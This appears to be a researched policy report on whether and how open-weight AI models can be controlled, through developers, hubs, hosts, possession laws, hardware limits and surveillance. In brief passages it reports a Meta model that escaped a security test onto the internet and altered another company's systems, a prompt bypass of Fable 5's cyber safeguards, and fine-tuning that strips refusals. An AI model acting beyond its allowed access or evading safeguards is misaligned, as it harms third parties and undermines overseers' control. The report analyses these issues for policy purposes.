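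K3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its weights sit in 896 blocks called experts, and only 16 of these are used for each token, the word fragment a model produces at each step. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) puts the weights active at any one step at 104 billion. The computer still has to hold the rest, because the next token may use other experts. A patient user could keep them in ordinary server memory, which is slower than the memory on AI chips but cheaper. The machine would read about 52 gigabytes for each token, so at 500 gigabytes a second, a plausible speed for a large server, it would produce at most ten tokens a second. Most people read no faster than that, but it would be far too slow for a commercial service.

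Open models come in every size between these two. The table's examples come from *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese benchmark for AI agents, which lists a Hugging Face address for each model.

| Model | Parameters | Weights at 4 bits | Smallest usual machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | 2 GB | Phone or laptop |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 16 GB | One gaming card |
| gpt-oss-120b | 120 billion | 60 GB | Three gaming cards or one data-centre chip |
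| Qwen3.5-397B | 397 billion | 200 GB | High-memory desktop or three data-centre chips |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | Two or three eight-chip servers |

A person who runs one of the first two models at home uses a hub once, to download it, and passes through no chokepoint afterwards. A keen hobbyist or a small firm can afford to run the middle two. Most users still need a host only for models the size of K3, because few people can spend several hundred thousand dollars on servers. A university, a mid-sized company, a well-funded criminal group or a government can, and might not even appear on the register in MIRI's draft treaty, which starts above 16 H100-equivalents. Twelve of Nvidia's H200 chips, which are as fast as H100s but have 141 gigabytes of memory each, would hold K3 with room to spare.

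### Before release

The developer is the last party that can keep a model from spreading at all. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues that a risk assessment before publication should decide how open an advanced model will be, with several steps between fully open and fully closed. To enforce this rule, officials would have to see test results from a few dozen companies, but they would learn nothing about the people who later use the models.

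A developer can also remove a dangerous ability before publishing. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot did so with K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, by reducing the hacking material in its training data. Removing an ability this way should last longer than training a model to refuse requests. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites the UK AI Security Institute's finding that a few dozen training examples can remove such safeguards within minutes. Restoring a missing skill takes more data and compute, because someone has to find the material and teach it to the model. It is hard to judge how much Moonshot's cut achieved, since the company itself decided what to remove.

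In the United States, even the review of closed models before release is voluntary, and the government has apparently left out open ones. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) finds this indefensible and gives Meta as an example. During a security test, the company's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet and altered another company's internal systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. It would be odd to test 1.1 but exempt 1.2, because Meta could no longer switch the model off once its weights were published.

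A duty to test before publication would still miss many models. It wouldn't bind developers abroad, and a thief or a careless partner can publish weights that the developer meant to restrict. In 2023 Meta gave selected researchers access to its first Llama model, and within about a week the weights were circulating on file-sharing networks. Anyone can also modify an open model and upload the result, and by Gomes's account Hugging Face held more than two million public models by 2025. Under the European Union's guidelines, a person who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the change is large. Gomes points out that removing safeguards takes so little compute that it falls far below that threshold.

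American free-speech law adds another difficulty. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends that any licensing system for them include free-speech protections. Courts are especially suspicious of rules that require permission before publication, so a licence for releasing weights might be harder to defend than a penalty after release, although a penalty would not bring the weights back.

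### What hubs remove

Hubs began moderating models only after a scandal, which *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) describes. In the summer of 2022, a YouTuber named Yannic Kilcher trained an open language model on more than 130 million posts from /pol/, a far-right board on 4chan. He used the model to post on the board over 30,000 times and uploaded it to Hugging Face, which had no policy for such a case. Three days later, the company's chief executive offered to leave the model online if Kilcher added warnings and switched off the one-click demonstration. The staff eventually blocked the model altogether.

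Hugging Face restricts a long list of content, including malware, harassment, nonconsensual sexual content, and material that promotes weapons development. Such a list is harder to apply to a model than to a video, because the same weights can write hate speech or help a researcher build a filter against it. Gorwa and Veale therefore treat models as tools as well as content. They found that the hubs largely regulate themselves, because the EU's AI Act treats a hub as neither a developer nor a user of the models it hosts.

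Hugging Face also enforces the licences that developers attach to their models, which can contain almost anything. In 2023 it removed a model that imitated Xi Jinping's singing voice, because the licence of one component prohibited political use. Hugging Face said the removal request came from the rights holder, and Gorwa and Veale could not establish whether officials had prompted it. GitHub, a site for sharing software, had received similar requests from the Chinese authorities in 2021 and apparently refused to remove the material worldwide. A hub can therefore remove a model quickly if it chooses to, on grounds that another hub would reject.

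The best evidence on how well hubs enforce their rules comes from image generators. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) looked for models that make pictures of real people. In the first of three steps, they collected every model tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a hub for image models, from its launch in November 2022 to the end of 2024. They found 34,439 models, which had been downloaded 14.9 million times in total. Some of the people depicted were not well known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. The models came from 2,804 uploaders, and one account had posted 975 of them.

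Hawkins and colleagues classified 15,349 variants of two popular open image models, Stable Diffusion and Flux, by hand from their names and descriptions. They judged 1,884 of the 10,191 variants on Civitai (about 18%) and 197 of the 5,158 on Hugging Face (about 4%) to be deepfake models. About 96% of the deepfake models depicted women.

Finally, the researchers compared these results with the sites' rules. Hugging Face prohibits content published without the consent of the people represented, yet it hosted nearly 200 deepfake models. Civitai prohibited suggestive pictures of real people on its pages but did not clearly prohibit models that make them, so an uploader could advertise such a model with a modest portrait and stay within the rules. Civitai's ban on photorealistic depictions of minors was much stricter, and the researchers found no model openly made to produce them. The site reported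 blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child abuse imagery.

These figures suggest that hubs can keep a type of model off their sites if they set a clear rule and enforce it. However, the gap between the two sites is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Civitai sample contained only small add-on files of the kind deepfake makers prefer. Uploaders also choose the names and tags, and someone with an illegal model has good reason to give it an innocuous name. Hawkins and colleagues did not run the models to check, for good ethical reasons.

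A determined user can also easily replace a deepfake model that a hub removes. According to online guides, making a new one takes about 20 photographs, 15 minutes and a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. A hub could prevent that only by removing the general-purpose model it is built on, which most people use for other things. Takedowns work better against casual users, who want a model that works at a click. The 14.9 million downloads suggest there are many such users, though one person can account for many downloads.

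A hub that inspects uploads observes only people who chose to publish something. Controlling who may download is far more invasive. Hugging Face already lets developers require users to accept a licence and hand over their contact details. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, an export control on open models would make such identity checks compulsory, which would destroy open access and do little about domestic misuse. Hawkins and colleagues reported that two versions of Stable Diffusion alone had about five million downloads a month on Hugging Face. A register of everyone who downloads a model would probably cover more people than all the training rules above 10^26 FLOP combined, but it would miss anyone who got the file from a friend.

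### What hosts can see

A host that sells a model's answers has to tell customers which models it offers. If American companies were banned from offering K3, officials could therefore check compliance by reading the companies' price lists. They wouldn't need to know who the customers are or what they ask, so the ban would be one of the least invasive rules available for finished weights.

张 reports that Fireworks, Together AI, Nebius, Baseten and DigitalOcean were all ready to run K3 on the day Moonshot published the weights. Most people who want a model that size would rather pay one of these companies by the token than buy servers. If these companies and the large American clouds stopped offering K3, small businesses in the United States would mostly stop using it within days.

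The rule becomes harder to enforce when a customer rents bare chips and loads the weights itself, because the cloud company's usage records don't show which model is running. The company could compare files with a list of digital fingerprints, but changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, and rounding the model to 4 bits changes nearly every weight. To recognise a modified K3, the company would have to examine the weights in the customer's private files or run the customer's system to test the model's behaviour. Banning modified versions as well would therefore require one or the other.

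Foreign hosts are the larger gap. Alibaba Cloud announced on release day that its servers supported K3 and that it would offer the model to customers, according to 凤凰网's *月之暗面全面开源Kimi K3，30分钟登顶开源社区趋势榜* (2026), and Huawei announced support on its own AI chips. An American order to stop serving K3 does not bind either company, and a customer abroad needs little more than a means of payment. For a model this size, a government can restrict access effectively through hosts within its own borders, but much less so through hosts abroad.

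### The American dispute over Kimi K3

K3 made these questions urgent in Washington because it came close to the best American models at a much lower price. American companies accused Chinese developers of distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Trump administration considered sanctions against the labs it suspected of this, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that officials also discussed making companies liable for hosting Chinese models.

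One proposal was to put Moonshot on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. This would restrict what Americans send to the company, such as chips and software. It would not by itself make it illegal to download weights that Moonshot had already published, though cautious hosts might drop them. Another proposal was to make hosts liable, which would affect everyone who rents the model from an American company but not people who run a copy on a private server.

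Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies responded on 24 July with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Microsoft published. The letter concedes that developers can't control weights once they are released, and that modified versions are hard to trace. But it argues that defenders against cyberattacks need models as good as the attackers', and that closed models concentrate risk in a few companies. Google and OpenAI signed within days, and by September the letter had more than 230 signatories, according to Sharma.

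Many of the signatories would have had to enforce a ban. They include Hugging Face, the three largest American clouds, and all five hosts that had K3 ready on the first day. These companies earn money when people download or run open models, so they have the same conflict of interest as chip sellers. A hub or host would probably obey a clear legal order, but officials should not expect it to search hard for disguised copies.

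Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a statement on 27 July denying that the company had ever wanted to ban open-weight models. Amodei considers models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He worries instead about authoritarian governments having the most powerful AI and attackers using AI for cyber or biological weapons. He argues that banning Chinese models in American companies would address neither, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He would instead keep powerful chips from China, stop large-scale distillation, and require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The tests would have to be global, so China would have to agree to them. Amodei admits that Anthropic, which sells closed models, would gain from a ban on open competitors, so on this point he is arguing against the company's commercial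 interest.

By mid-October the US government had neither put the Chinese model companies on the Entity List nor banned their models from the commercial market. Congress was working on restricting the government's own purchases, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). The China FIREWALL Act, a House bill introduced on 1 October, would stop federal agencies from buying or using Chinese models and software built on them. The Senate's defence bill would impose a similar ban on the Pentagon and include "derivative models", which are copies that someone has fine-tuned, rounded, merged with others or distilled. Neither bill had become law. Moonshot kept publishing weights and had put those of K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face by 5 November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026).

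Under a purchasing rule, officials only have to monitor companies that sell to the government. A supplier would have to state which model its software uses, and the agency buying it could demand documents or an audit and cancel the contract if the answer was false. Some suppliers would lie or not know, since a programmer can download a modified Chinese model under an unfamiliar name. Still, the purpose is to keep certain software out of government systems, and a rule that works for most contracts would achieve much of that.

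Companies that try to impose such rules on their staff have had limited success. Gomes cites a 2025 Gartner survey in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. Suspicion is weak evidence, and the survey concerned web chatbots more than downloaded models. To enforce the rules better, employers would have to monitor employees' computers, which is often lawful when the employer owns them.

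### How complete a ban has to be

MacCarthy generally supports open models and would ban only those that fail a safety assessment. The usual objection, which MacCarthy quotes from the journalist Tony Peng, is that published weights spread around the world "in minutes", so a ban would hinder honest companies while attackers abroad download the model anyway. MacCarthy replies that people must get weights from a site such as Hugging Face or run them on a cloud such as Amazon's, and American law can reach both. A ban would push a dangerous model into the same underground as stolen credit cards, where ordinary companies and users would not follow. Governments ban guns and child abuse images for the same reason, although some people break those laws.

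Peng's figure of minutes is about right for small models and for large data centres. On a 100-megabit home connection, a 30-billion-parameter model at 4 bits downloads in 20 minutes, but K3 would take 31 hours. A data centre with a connection a hundred times faster needs about 20 minutes for K3. If a ban came a day after publication, there would therefore already be copies in many countries, mostly held by organisations. MacCarthy's argument is stronger for a model that fails its test before publication, but then the developer has to comply, and the hubs matter only if it doesn't.

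MacCarthy and Peng mostly disagree about what a ban is for. If the aim is to reduce ordinary commercial use, hubs and hosts are enough, since the ban can miss some users, as a fuel tax can miss some gallons. If the aim is to deny a weapon to every attacker, the arithmetic is much less kind. Suppose N people try independently to get a working copy and each still succeeds with probability p. The chance that at least one of them gets it is

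1 − (1 − p)^N.

If a ban stops nine attempts in ten, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten attackers succeeds. With a hundred attackers, at least one success is practically certain. To keep the chance below 10% against a hundred, the ban would have to stop about 999 attempts in 1,000. Even that estimate is optimistic because it treats the attempts as independent, when the first person to get a copy can give it to the others.

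How much an incomplete ban helps depends on the kind of harm. The damage from fraud and ordinary hacking grows with the number of attackers, so a ban that left a country with a tenth as many would greatly reduce the damage and be worth having. But one person could start a pandemic. MacCarthy describes a researcher at the nonprofit CivAI who asked a Chinese open model without safeguards how to make poliovirus in order to start a pandemic, and the model answered. The example does not show that the instructions would have worked, but if they did, anyone with a copy of the model could still get them after Hugging Face removed it. Enforcement would then have to reach private machines, as it has with child abuse images, which are also illegal to possess.

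Amodei's objection to banning Chinese models in American companies rests on the same distinction, since the companies a ban would stop are not the attackers. MacCarthy doesn't really deny this. He sees offshore hosts and users as the remaining problem and cooperation with China as the answer, since China already works with the United States against child abuse networks and online fraud. Such cooperation would make the hubs and hosts a much better chokepoint for new models, though it would not recall those already released.

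Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, also argues that developers lose control at publication and that export controls can work only at the right chokepoints. In June 2026 a single export order led Anthropic to switch off two of its closed models worldwide, but no order to Moonshot could do that to the open-weight K3. Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, question whether a ban on open-weight models could be implemented and ask how it would affect digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it depends on.

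### Where displaced users go

A ban can also reduce what officials know. Gomes argues that when access is restricted and users have no supervised alternative, they move to unofficial tools, foreign clouds and providers outside Western regulation. American hosts keep customer records that a court can demand after a crime. Such records are harder to get if the user has moved to a foreign host, and a user who downloads a smaller model and runs it at home leaves almost none.

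Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, is mainly concerned with poorer countries. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those offer the chips AI needs, according to research the paper cites. Elsewhere, a hospital or ministry can either send its data abroad or run a small open model on the servers it has. Restrictions would take away the second choice. Just Security warned in August 2026 that shutting down American open models would turn the rest of the world towards Chinese ones.

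The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Gomes points to a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, to the growth of Hugging Face, and to programs such as Ollama that let people run models at home. The smuggling shows that people evade restrictions on chips, which are scarce and valuable, but it is little evidence of how many would evade a restriction on one model among thousands. Hugging Face and Ollama grew while open models were legal, so a ban cannot have driven people to them. No country has yet imposed a broad ban on open weights and measured where the users went.

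The size of the displacement would also depend on the substitutes available. A business that loses K3 at an American host can switch to another open model there or to a closed one, and most would probably do that before buying servers or signing a contract with Alibaba. Gomes accepts part of this. In the paper's second scenario, governments restrict open weights but subsidise access to monitored clouds, and more users stay where officials can audit them. The users who remain outside are those trying to evade oversight, whom a security rule is meant to catch.

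That scenario reduces privacy, because a monitored cloud can observe every customer it keeps. Gomes prefers to leave weights open and put the checks into hardware, with chips that prove what they are running and limits on the work that unverified chips may do. Data-centre operators could install such chips as they replace old ones, but the gaming cards already in people's homes lack this function and can run a 30-billion-parameter model today.

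## What would enforcing a rule on people's own computers require?

Once a person has downloaded a small open model to a gaming PC, regulators can act only on the person or the machine. The mildest approach is to make possessing the model a crime and prosecute owners the police find while investigating something else. Officials could also register who buys powerful graphics cards, make manufacturers limit what the cards can do, or have software search the files on every computer.

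| Rule | Who is observed | What officials learn | Search power needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possession offence | Suspects in particular cases | Whatever is on their devices | A warrant for one person's home and devices |
| Register of card sales | Every buyer | Name, address and type of card | Access to shops' records |
| Limit in a card's software | Nobody, unless the software reports back | Nothing, or what each owner runs | None, but the manufacturer must keep control of the card |
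| Scan of stored files | Every owner | Which files match a list or look suspicious | A search of every device, without suspicion |

A government could go further and order internet providers to block transfers of forbidden model weights, which would require the providers to inspect everyone's traffic.

### Making possession a crime

The United Kingdom has passed a law against possessing one kind of AI model. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a crime to make or adapt a "thing" for creating child sexual abuse images, or to possess, supply or offer to supply one. A thing can be a program, a service or information in electronic form, so a file of model weights qualifies. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

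According to the Home Office's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, ministers wanted the offence because existing law banned abuse images but not the models modified to produce them. Offenders make these models by training an ordinary image model further on abuse images, or on pictures of a particular child, and some sell the result. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that traces abuse material, found a single webpage linking to models that imitated 128 named victims.

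The offence does not cover general-purpose image models that nobody made or adapted for this use, even if someone could misuse them. The Home Office says the law will not criminalise AI developers. To work out what a model was adapted for, a court can look at its training data, its name and the messages its owner sent. This would be much harder for a program that can check only the model's weights.

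People who receive such a model unasked have a defence if they do not keep it for an unreasonable time. So does anyone who can prove they did not know what it was and had no reason to suspect. A company that stores a user's files commits no offence if it did not know about the model and removes it promptly once it finds out. The section therefore gives hubs a reason to act on complaints but does not require them to search. The government has used other laws to require platforms to search. Most recently, *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material* (2026) announced in November that pornography sites would have to use detection technology.

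Prosecutors could not use the new offence straight away. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* became law on 29 April 2026, but section 255 leaves most starting dates to ministers. Only certain provisions came into force on 29 June, according to the law firm DWF's guide for police forces, also titled *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). In late August the official text of Part 5 of the Act still marked section 72 as "prospective", meaning it had not yet taken effect.

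Section 72 gives the police no power to scan private computers for forbidden models. Police would have to find these models the way they find other hidden files, through a tip, an undercover purchase or a device seized in another case. The Act creates a separate search power at the border, which the Home Office calls a "unique chokepoint" because travellers cannot avoid it. If a customs officer reasonably suspects that a phone or laptop contains child abuse material, the officer can require its owner to unlock it. A scan of about 15 seconds then compares the files with a police database of known abuse images, without copying them. Because the scan looks only for known images, it misses new ones and would presumably miss a model too.

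In voluntary trials of the scan, about 20% of the people asked refused. Officers examined 44 devices, and 70% of them yielded useful intelligence, a third of it relevant to child protection. The highest official estimate is that 840,000 people in the UK, about 1.5% of adults, have a sexual interest in children, so the officers had evidently chosen carefully whom to ask, and the results are a poor guide to travellers in general. The quick scan is narrow, but under the new power a traveller who refuses it without good reason can face arrest, and officers can seize the device and copy everything on it.

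An American case shows how an investigation can reach someone's home computer without general scanning. As the Seventh Circuit's *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) recounts, Meta reported an Instagram user in October 2023 for sending a minor what appeared to be AI-generated abuse images. It sent the report to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for such reports. The police linked the account to Anderegg and searched his home under a warrant that also covered his laptop, phones and other devices. The government alleges that he had installed the open model Stable Diffusion on the laptop and added components to it.

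The same case shows a limit on possession offences in the United States. On 25 August 2026 the appeals court upheld the dismissal of the charge against Anderegg of possessing the images, but the charges of producing and distributing them and sending them to a minor remained. The Supreme Court ruled in 1969 that people may keep obscene material at home, and in 2002 it rejected the government's arguments for banning virtual child abuse images. It has allowed bans on possessing images of real children, but the government conceded that the images in this case showed no real children. The appeals judges had "some concerns" about applying such old precedents to modern image generators, but held that only the Supreme Court could change them. *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) notes that Britain has no comparable protection for private possession.

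The ruling concerns pictures, and a court might treat a model that helps people make weapons differently. Still, an American government that banned possession of weights could expect a constitutional challenge. It could avoid part of the problem by punishing only those who make or distribute the model. The British Act does this for tools that fake intimate pictures. *Purported intimate image generators* creates an offence headed "Making or supplying", with no mention of possession. The police can then concentrate on sellers and websites, which have to advertise to find customers.

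A possession offence deters people who have something to lose, and it lets the police act when they find a copy. Most private copies will probably go unnoticed, because a person who runs a model alone and shares nothing gives nobody a reason to look. So the offence cannot reliably prevent a catastrophe that requires only one copy.

### Registering graphics cards

A register of sales would cover many more people but contain less information about each. Shops would record who bought a graphics card capable of running the forbidden models. American pharmacies have done something similar since 2006 for cold medicines containing pseudoephedrine, which can be used to make methamphetamine. They check the buyer's identity, limit the quantity and keep a log that the police can inspect.

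Buyers found ways around the medicine logs. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2013 that the number of home drug laboratories discovered had fallen after the restrictions but was rising again by 2008, partly because people making the drugs recruited groups of buyers who each bought a small amount. Someone who wants to run a 30-billion-parameter model could avoid a register of graphics cards more easily, because one card is enough and a second-hand seller is unlikely to ask for identification. The register would also initially omit the hundreds of millions of cards already in use.

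Nearly everyone on the register would be innocent. If 1,000 of 100 million registered owners ran a forbidden model, officials would have 100,000 names for every offender and no way to tell who the offender was. They could use the register to confirm that a suspect owned a suitable card, but they would find that out anyway when they searched the suspect's property with a warrant.

Sales records would be more useful for finding people who build training clusters from gaming cards. Depending on the number format, it takes between 40 and 100 of the best gaming cards to match the peak speed of 16 H100s, the threshold at which MIRI's draft treaty begins monitoring. A shop could report only customers who bought dozens of cards and leave ordinary players off the list. This would extend the monitoring of training to a few more businesses but do nothing about people who run finished models.

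### Limits in drivers and firmware

A graphics card needs a driver, the software through which the operating system controls it, and firmware, the software stored on the card. A manufacturer can program either to refuse or slow down certain work. If the limit works without reporting anything, nobody learns about the owner, so it involves less surveillance than a sales register. But it reduces what every owner can do with the card, including those who have never broken a rule.

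Nvidia tried to enforce a rule on its customers' computers in 2021, when people were buying gaming cards in bulk to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency that paid people for running long calculations on their computers. *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021), the company's announcement, said the driver for its new RTX 3060 card would detect Ethereum mining and roughly halve its efficiency. Nvidia wanted the cards to reach gamers, and it offered miners a separate line of processors without graphics functions.

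Nvidia's mining limit was narrow from the start. ITPro's *Nvidia's RTX 3060 GPU will self-throttle if used for crypto mining* reported that it covered only Ethereum's mining algorithm and similar ones, so people could still mine other currencies at full speed. PC Gamer's *Nvidia is 'not limiting the performance of GPUs already sold'* reported that it also did not apply to cards customers already owned.

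The limit failed within weeks of the card's launch because of Nvidia's own mistake. In mid-March the company released a driver for developers that removed the limit on some cards. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* notes that the card's security checks could not prevent this, because the driver was a genuine Nvidia product. Nvidia withdrew the driver and restored the limit in a later one, according to Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again*. It then put stronger limits on most of its new gaming cards, but outside programmers had defeated those too by May 2022. Ethereum stopped using mining that September, so miners' demand for the cards disappeared for a reason unrelated to the limits.

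Nvidia's problem was fairly easy. It designed the cards, wrote the drivers and wanted only to make mining less profitable, so it could tolerate missing some miners. The limiter may well have put off some buyers in its first year. Fewer people would probably have a financial motive to defeat a safety rule, but once someone published a working method, all of them could use it.

Recognising a forbidden AI model is also harder than recognising a mining algorithm. Ethereum mining was a particular calculation that games don't perform. Forbidden and permitted language models both consist mostly of matrix multiplications, and two models with the same architecture make the card perform almost exactly the same steps. To tell them apart, the driver would have to identify the weights or examine the answers, so it would be scanning the user's data as well as limiting the card. A manufacturer could instead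 slow down all large models, but that would hurt everyone who uses them lawfully, and it might affect games too, since many now use neural networks to sharpen their images. Controls built into the chip would be harder to remove than a driver, but a government could rely on them only in chips not yet sold.

### Scanning everyone's files

Scanning is the only one of these measures that looks for the forbidden models themselves on everyone's computers. Its main difficulty is that violators are rare. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a country has 100 million devices and 1,000 of them hold a forbidden model. A test catches 99% of the violators and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else:

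true alarms = 1,000 × 0.99 = 990

false alarms = 99,999,000 × 0.001 ≈ 100,000.

Fewer than 1% of the people flagged have done anything wrong. If two officers spent half a day on each alarm, the visits would occupy about 450 officers for a year, not counting laboratory examinations of computers. The test would still miss ten violators. For even half the alarms to be correct, it could wrongly flag no more than about one innocent device in 100,000.

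A second test would help if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. With the same error rates, it would reduce the false alarms to about 100 and still catch 980 violators. But officials would have to inspect all 101,000 flagged devices more closely, and two programs that look at the same weights may well make the same mistakes. If the forbidden model were popular enough to have a million violators, about ten in eleven of the devices flagged by the first test would be real violations, but the state would then have to deal with a million offenders.

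Large data centres don't raise these problems. A government with 300 to check can inspect every one, whether or not a test has flagged it. If each visit took five inspectors a week, around 35 inspectors could visit them all in a year. Even a test that wrongly flagged a tenth of the sites would produce only 30 false alarms, and an engineer could explain most of them on the spot.

How the test recognises a model matters as much as the number of devices. Exact fingerprints would cause almost no false alarms, but they would miss every copy whose weights had been rounded to fit on a gaming card. A looser test would catch more altered copies but also wrongly flag more related legal models. A scan with few false alarms would therefore mainly find people who had made no effort to hide.

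Apple had to solve a similar problem for photographs. In August 2021 it announced that iPhones in the United States would compare pictures with a list of known child abuse images before uploading them to iCloud, its online storage service. A system called NeuralHash would compute a fingerprint for each picture, designed to stay the same if the picture was resized or compressed. Cryptography would keep Apple from learning about any match until an account had about 30. Apple's staff would then review the matching pictures and report the account to NCMEC if they confirmed the matches.

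Apple required 30 matches to limit false alarms. In a technical review published that month, the company assumed that one innocent photograph in a million might match the list by accident. Someone with 100,000 photographs would then have 0.1 false matches on average, so reaching 30 by chance would be practically impossible. Apple put the risk of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion a year. A search for AI models could not use this method, because a person who breaks the rule may have only one forbidden file.

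Critics worried more about government misuse than about error rates. Abelson, Anderson, Bellovin and colleagues (2021), a group of leading computer security researchers, argued in *Bugs in Our Pockets* that once scanning software is on people's devices, a government can demand that it search for something else, and the owners may never know. Apple had already promised in August to refuse such demands and to use only fingerprints supplied by child-safety organisations in at least two countries. Within two weeks of the announcement, programmers had produced different pictures with the same NeuralHash fingerprint. The system had further checks, so this did not break it by itself, but it weakened confidence in the rate of accidental matches because an attacker could now make innocent-looking pictures match on purpose.

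Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022. In August 2023 it told a campaign group that wanted the scanning revived that looking for one type of content would lead to bulk surveillance, which was largely what its critics had said. No law had required the plan, and a government could have persisted where Apple, worried about its customers, gave way. But Apple had chosen the kind of file that the public most wants found, and its plan didn't cover pictures that stayed on the phone. Enforcing a ban on AI models would require searching the files that people never upload.

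### Bostrom's argument for universal surveillance

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made the best-known case that such surveillance might nevertheless be necessary. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white or grey, meaning helpful or mixed in their effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Nuclear weapons were not a black ball, partly because making them takes rare materials and large industrial plants. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear explosion at home out of sand and a few other ordinary materials.

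In that world, he argues, civilisation could not have survived in its present form. States cannot watch everyone closely enough to stop a crime that one person prepares in private, and a large population always contains a few people who would use such a weapon. If one person in ten million were willing, there would be 800 in a world of eight billion. Deterrence would not stop those who wanted to die, and arrest afterwards would be useless, so the police would have to prevent practically every attempt.

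Bostrom illustrates what this might take with a "high-tech panopticon". Everyone would wear a tag with cameras and microphones, and software would interpret the recordings and alert human officers to anything suspicious. Bostrom does not recommend building this now, but he argues that if a black ball of this kind appeared and nobody could keep it out of people's hands, near-universal surveillance might be the only way to survive. He thinks it prudent to develop some of the capacity beforehand, though he admits that this would help a future tyrant.

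That admission leads to the most serious objection, which is that surveillance could help a dictatorship last. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), published in a book Bostrom co-edited, the economist Bryan Caplan had already argued that a lasting world dictatorship would be a global catastrophe, and that better surveillance would make one more stable. People who could watch everyone could also find their opponents before they organised. Bostrom's argument therefore holds only if the weapon is more dangerous than the watchers. That is easy to accept for homemade nuclear bombs, because the thought experiment makes disaster almost certain. The comparison is much harder for an actual AI model, because people can only estimate its dangers, and a mistaken estimate could leave permanent surveillance in place.

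The panopticon would also produce many false alarms. If its software wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the world's eight billion people each day, human officers would have to check eight million innocent people a day. Better software would reduce that number, and an officer could dismiss many alarms by watching a few seconds of video. But the system would still have to find a few hundred attackers who knew about it and had strong reason to look normal.

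Others reply that society can defend itself against a dangerous capability without controlling everyone who has it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi, Greaves, Heim and Anderljung, 2024) argues that restricting AI capabilities becomes less feasible as more developers acquire them, and recommends that governments prepare to avoid, resist and recover from the harm. For example, someone with a model that can design a pathogen still has to make the pathogen, and companies that sell synthetic DNA can check what customers order. Vaccines and air filters can then limit an outbreak. Heim and Anderljung also helped make the case for governing compute, so they evidently regard control of chips as only part of the answer.

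Bostrom replies that some weapons may have no adequate defence. No shelter protects a city from a homemade nuclear bomb, and a vaccine could arrive too late for a fast pandemic. How closely AI resembles his bomb example depends on what an attacker needs besides the model. If making a pathogen requires supplies from a limited number of companies, checking the orders they receive could still stop an attacker after the weights are released, and it is much less invasive than searching every computer. Laboratory machines that make DNA on the spot would make those checks less effective. A cyberattack needs no special supplies, but the people responsible for the target can repair its software without knowing who has the model.

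## Does enforcement at a few points threaten freedom in other ways?

Enforcing AI rules through a few companies avoids searching private computers, but a government that can give orders to those companies can cut off everyone who depends on them. This happened in the United States on 12 June 2026, when Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign person could have access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone.

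### The order of 12 June

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days earlier. They are the same underlying model, but Fable, the public version, had safeguards meant to stop people from using it to attack computer systems. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners working on cyber defence. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt Fable into identifying software vulnerabilities and, in one case, producing code that showed how to exploit one.

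The government and the company disagreed about how serious this was. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the bypass made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* replied that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them. The company later reported that GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 had found the same ones, and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in the result. If the results are right, the order denied foreigners an ability they could still get from a Chinese model.

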